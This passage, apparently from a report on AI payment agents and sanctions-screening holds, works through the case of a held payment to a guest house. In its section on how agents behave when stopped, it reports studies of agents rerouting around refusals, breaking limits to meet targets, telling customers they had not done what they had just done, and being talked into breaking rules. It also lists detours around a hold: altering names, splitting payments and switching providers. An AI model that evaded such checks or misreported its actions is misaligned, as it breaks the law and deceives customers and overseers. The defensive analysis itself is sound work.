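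| Beridze is the listed man and no licence or exemption applies | The bank freezes it and reports to OFAC | Gives Anna the bank's notice and contact details, and pays him nothing further |

A payee who never replies is the hardest case. If he is the listed man, US law requires the bank to freeze the money rather than return it, so the bank has to judge the match on the evidence it has before it returns anything. For the same reason, Anna cannot end the review by cancelling her trip.

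### What the agent may tell Anna

Anti-money-laundering law forbids "tipping off", which means telling a customer or anyone else that a firm has reported a suspicion to the authorities or is investigating one. In the EU, this ban is in Article 39 of the current anti-money-laundering directive and will move to Article 73 of the new regulation on 10 July 2027. Holding a payment over a name match does not always lead to such a report, but a careless explanation of the hold could reveal one.

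Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested AI agents in a simulated bank whose manual told them to say that a held transfer was "under standard processing". Two language models that judged the conversations often labelled this phrase misleading, and Huyut had to exclude those labels. The label has some merit, because Anna could reasonably conclude from the phrase that nothing was wrong and that Beridze would soon be paid.

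A truthful message can still be discreet: "Your bank is checking this payment. The guest house has not received the money. You will hear by Thursday." The bank should use the same wording for holds over fraud, missing data and sanctions, so that the wording does not reveal the reason. It should also send the agent only the status, the date and a contact, so the agent cannot disclose the reason in a chat or in an activity log that the user can open.

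### What the agent must not do while it waits

The agent must not alter the payee's name, split the payment or send it through another provider, even if doing so might get the room booked, because each of these undermines the check.

Even a well-meant correction to the name is a problem, so if the guest house sends a fuller version, the agent should add it to the case next to the original and let the reviewer compare them. Splitting the $220 into smaller payments does not help because any sum paid to a listed person is a breach.

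Another provider would not know about the first firm's doubts. *Provable Compliance* notes that US sanctions also forbid transactions that evade or avoid the rules. If Beridze were the listed man, the second payment would be harder to excuse, because the agent's log would show that a bank had already stopped the first. He might also be paid twice if he were someone else.

The agent may book a different guest house, because that pays someone else. But Beridze would lose a customer, so the agent should leave that choice to Anna. If the problem is an intermediary bank, rerouting the payment may be the right fix, but the agent should do so only when the firm that stopped the payment tells it to.

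### How agents behave when something stops them

Developers largely train and test agents on whether they finish the task. When an agent hits an obstacle, such as a web page that fails to load, the user usually wants it to find another way. A compliance hold is an exception because the right result may be an unfinished task, and an agent rewarded only for completed bookings has no incentive to treat a hold differently.

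*From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in simulated tasks that included payments mostly respected a refusal that gave its reason, but treated an unexplained failure much like a technical fault and often looked for another way. This is an argument against the vague refusals and bare "error" receipts that some payment systems return. When a payment is held, the agent should be told explicitly to wait and not retry. The bank should also enforce the hold by stopping any further payment from Anna's account to the same payee until it closes the case.

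In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents under security restrictions that the agents saw only as errors. Under the strictest rules, success rates fell by 7 to 18 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Some agents retried, some looked for another route and some gave up. Most of the additional failures came from running out of time or giving a wrong answer, and few came from stopping early. Seven of the 89 tasks had become impossible, so stopping was the only good result for those. The study covered programming rather than payments, but an agent that kept trying to get past a bank's hold could issue a new payment instruction with each attempt.

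An agent may break a rule even when it can recognize the violation. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested agents in 40 scenarios where breaking a legal, ethical or safety limit helped them hit a performance target. One version of the instructions ordered the agent to hit the target, and the other only stated it. When asked afterwards, models that broke a limit often rated their own conduct as unethical.

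Huyut's results are more encouraging. Four open-weight models served customers of the simulated bank in 3,120 conversations. The manual required the models to screen each transfer's recipient and, after a match, to hold the transfer, report it and avoid tipping off the customer. The simulation did not block forbidden actions, and in half the cases the customer was in a hurry and threatened to leave.

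The agents handled 98% to 100% of the screening cases correctly when the manual was in their instructions, and 90% when they had to search for the relevant rule. A developer should therefore put the rule about holds in the agent's permanent instructions. But the agents in this test worked for the bank, had a tool for holding transfers and received a clear screening result. An agent that works for Anna and meets an ambiguous hold from outside has a harder task, and nobody appears to have published a test of it.

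Huyut also found that agents misreported their own actions. In 26% of the 287 conversations where the agent broke any of the bank's rules, it told the customer that it had not done what it had just done. Typically, it cancelled a loan after the deadline and then explained that the deadline had passed. Firms should therefore check the payment log to see whether an agent respected a hold, because the chat may be wrong.

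Deliberate manipulation is another risk. In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to talk financial agents into breaking rules in simulated business systems. In the compliance and money laundering scenarios, 12% to 52% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may resist better, but a hold written only into the agent's instructions is still weaker than one the bank enforces.

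### Should every alert go to a person?

The argument for sending every alert to a reviewer is strongest when the bank has only a name. If the payment does not include a date of birth, a reviewer can ask for it but a model cannot find it, and the bank cannot recover money after it reaches a listed person. Reviewing every alert also means that an employee can explain each decision.

The main objection is scale. See and Tan argue that payments by agents will lose most of their benefit if compliance stays manual and slow. In *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025), rules for spotting money laundering raised 3,055,724 alerts on 816,227 trades in digital collectibles. At 12 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 611,000 hours, or about 340 years of work for one employee. Sanctions screening raises far fewer alerts per payment, but automated buying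 could bring the total to a similar level. Reviewers who see thousands of false matches are also more likely to miss a real one.

### Letting models clear the low-risk alerts

FTI Consulting's *Beyond Speculation* (2026) describes a system in which software scores each alert and an agent sends low-risk, high-confidence cases for automatic clearance. The agent looks up missing facts for some of the others and passes the risky or doubtful ones to investigators. FTI sells advice on such systems and gives no error rates. Axelsen and colleagues worked with a Danish firm to build a similar prototype, in which fixed rules decide the cases they can and language models investigate the rest and log their reasons.

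The best argument for this policy is the amount of reviewing it saves. The earlier example had 10,010 customer alerts, of which 10 were real matches. Sending them all to people at £12 each costs about £120,000. At the best model's error rates, investigators would review about 52 alerts for about £600, and the expected cost of clearing listed people would be about £7,800, for a total of roughly £8,400.

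The argument against letting a model clear alerts is that nobody sees the true matches it misses, and an audit of random samples will seldom find one. Planted test customers can reveal these misses, and they should include extra cases of the kinds that models handle worst, such as names from other scripts. The model also needs full records. If the date of birth is missing, the bank should treat the alert as uncertain, whatever the model's confidence score.

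### Paying only payees already screened

A third policy avoids most holds by letting agents pay only people and firms that somebody has already checked. The payee proves his identity once, to a firm that can keep his documents, and buyers do not have to wait. OFAC supports part of this in its instant-payment guidance, where it considers payments lower risk when they fit a customer's past behaviour and the bank has already vetted them. Card payments come close to this policy because the payment provider has screened the guest house's owner.

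Such a list needs constant upkeep. CBUAE allows banks to keep a "white list" of names they have already cleared, provided they keep screening them. If many agents rely on one firm's list, one faulty setting at that firm affects every payment. The policy also shuts out new and small sellers. Every agent could exclude a person with a common name who fails the first check, and he would have no held payment to alert him.

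The best default for payment agents is to pay payees who have already been screened, because the check happens where the data are held and before anyone is waiting. A person should review any new payee identified only by name. Models can reasonably clear alerts on customers with full records, provided the bank keeps testing the models with planted cases. This combination still delays some innocent people, but mostly only once each.

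### Payments that take ten seconds

For instant euro transfers, banks screen their customers daily against the EU's own list instead of checking each transfer against it. An alert from the US or UK list can still stop a transfer, and a reviewer cannot investigate a name in the ten seconds allowed. OFAC says the speed of a payment system should not discourage banks from applying controls.

An agent can help by asking the bank to screen a payee before it orders the payment. Anna's agent may spend an hour comparing guest houses, and it could send the likely payee's details to her bank while she decides. The bank would reply that it is ready to pay the guest house or that it needs more time. OFAC's distinction between asking about a payment and ordering one suggests that a genuine enquiry does not by itself create funds to freeze. The bank should offer this service only to identified customers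 and keep a record of their enquiries, because people could otherwise use it to test the bank's screening.

If an alert still stops the instant payment, the bank may move it to a slower channel with the data unchanged and the alert attached. The agent should not do this on its own, because a new transfer would arrive without the alert.

### When both sides are agents

An agent may also buy something from another agent, such as a 2p weather forecast. Reviewing an uncertain match would cost 400 times that price, but the cost rule is no looser for small payments, because most of the cost of a breach does not depend on the amount. The buyer's cheapest response is to use another seller, which costs it almost nothing. However, a wrongly matched seller could lose thousands of sales without learning why.

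*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) suggests that a payment agent could call a separate screening agent before paying a new counterparty. The screening agent's answer would have to be auditable, because a missed match has legal consequences. It would also have to name the person or company behind the seller, since checking an agent's own name against a sanctions list would not be useful. The screening agent would need to be able to answer "unresolved", which the buyer must treat as a reason to wait. Paying for a clearance would show that the buyer took care, but it would not excuse a breach under strict liability.

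### An appeal for the payee

In most of these arrangements, Beridze has the most to lose and the least information. He is not a customer of Anna's bank, he may not know that she tried to pay him, and her agent may no longer be pursuing the payment. OFAC does not confirm false matches, so there is no public authority he can ask for a ruling.

A workable appeal would start with the bank telling him, through his own bank, that it is holding a payment and what it needs from him, unless secrecy rules prevent this. He should be able to reply without going through Anna or her agent, and if he disputes the result, a different reviewer should look at the case. The bank should answer by a fixed date, even if it can give only the outcome.

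He also needs the next guest's bank to accept the result, but that bank will not see the note that Anna's bank keeps about him. His own bank could send other banks a signed statement that it has compared his documents with the entry. The guidance on instant payments mentions tools that share information between banks as a way to reduce false matches. Each bank would remain liable for its own payments, so some would still ask for his identity card, but the statement could let a cautious bank clear him in minutes.
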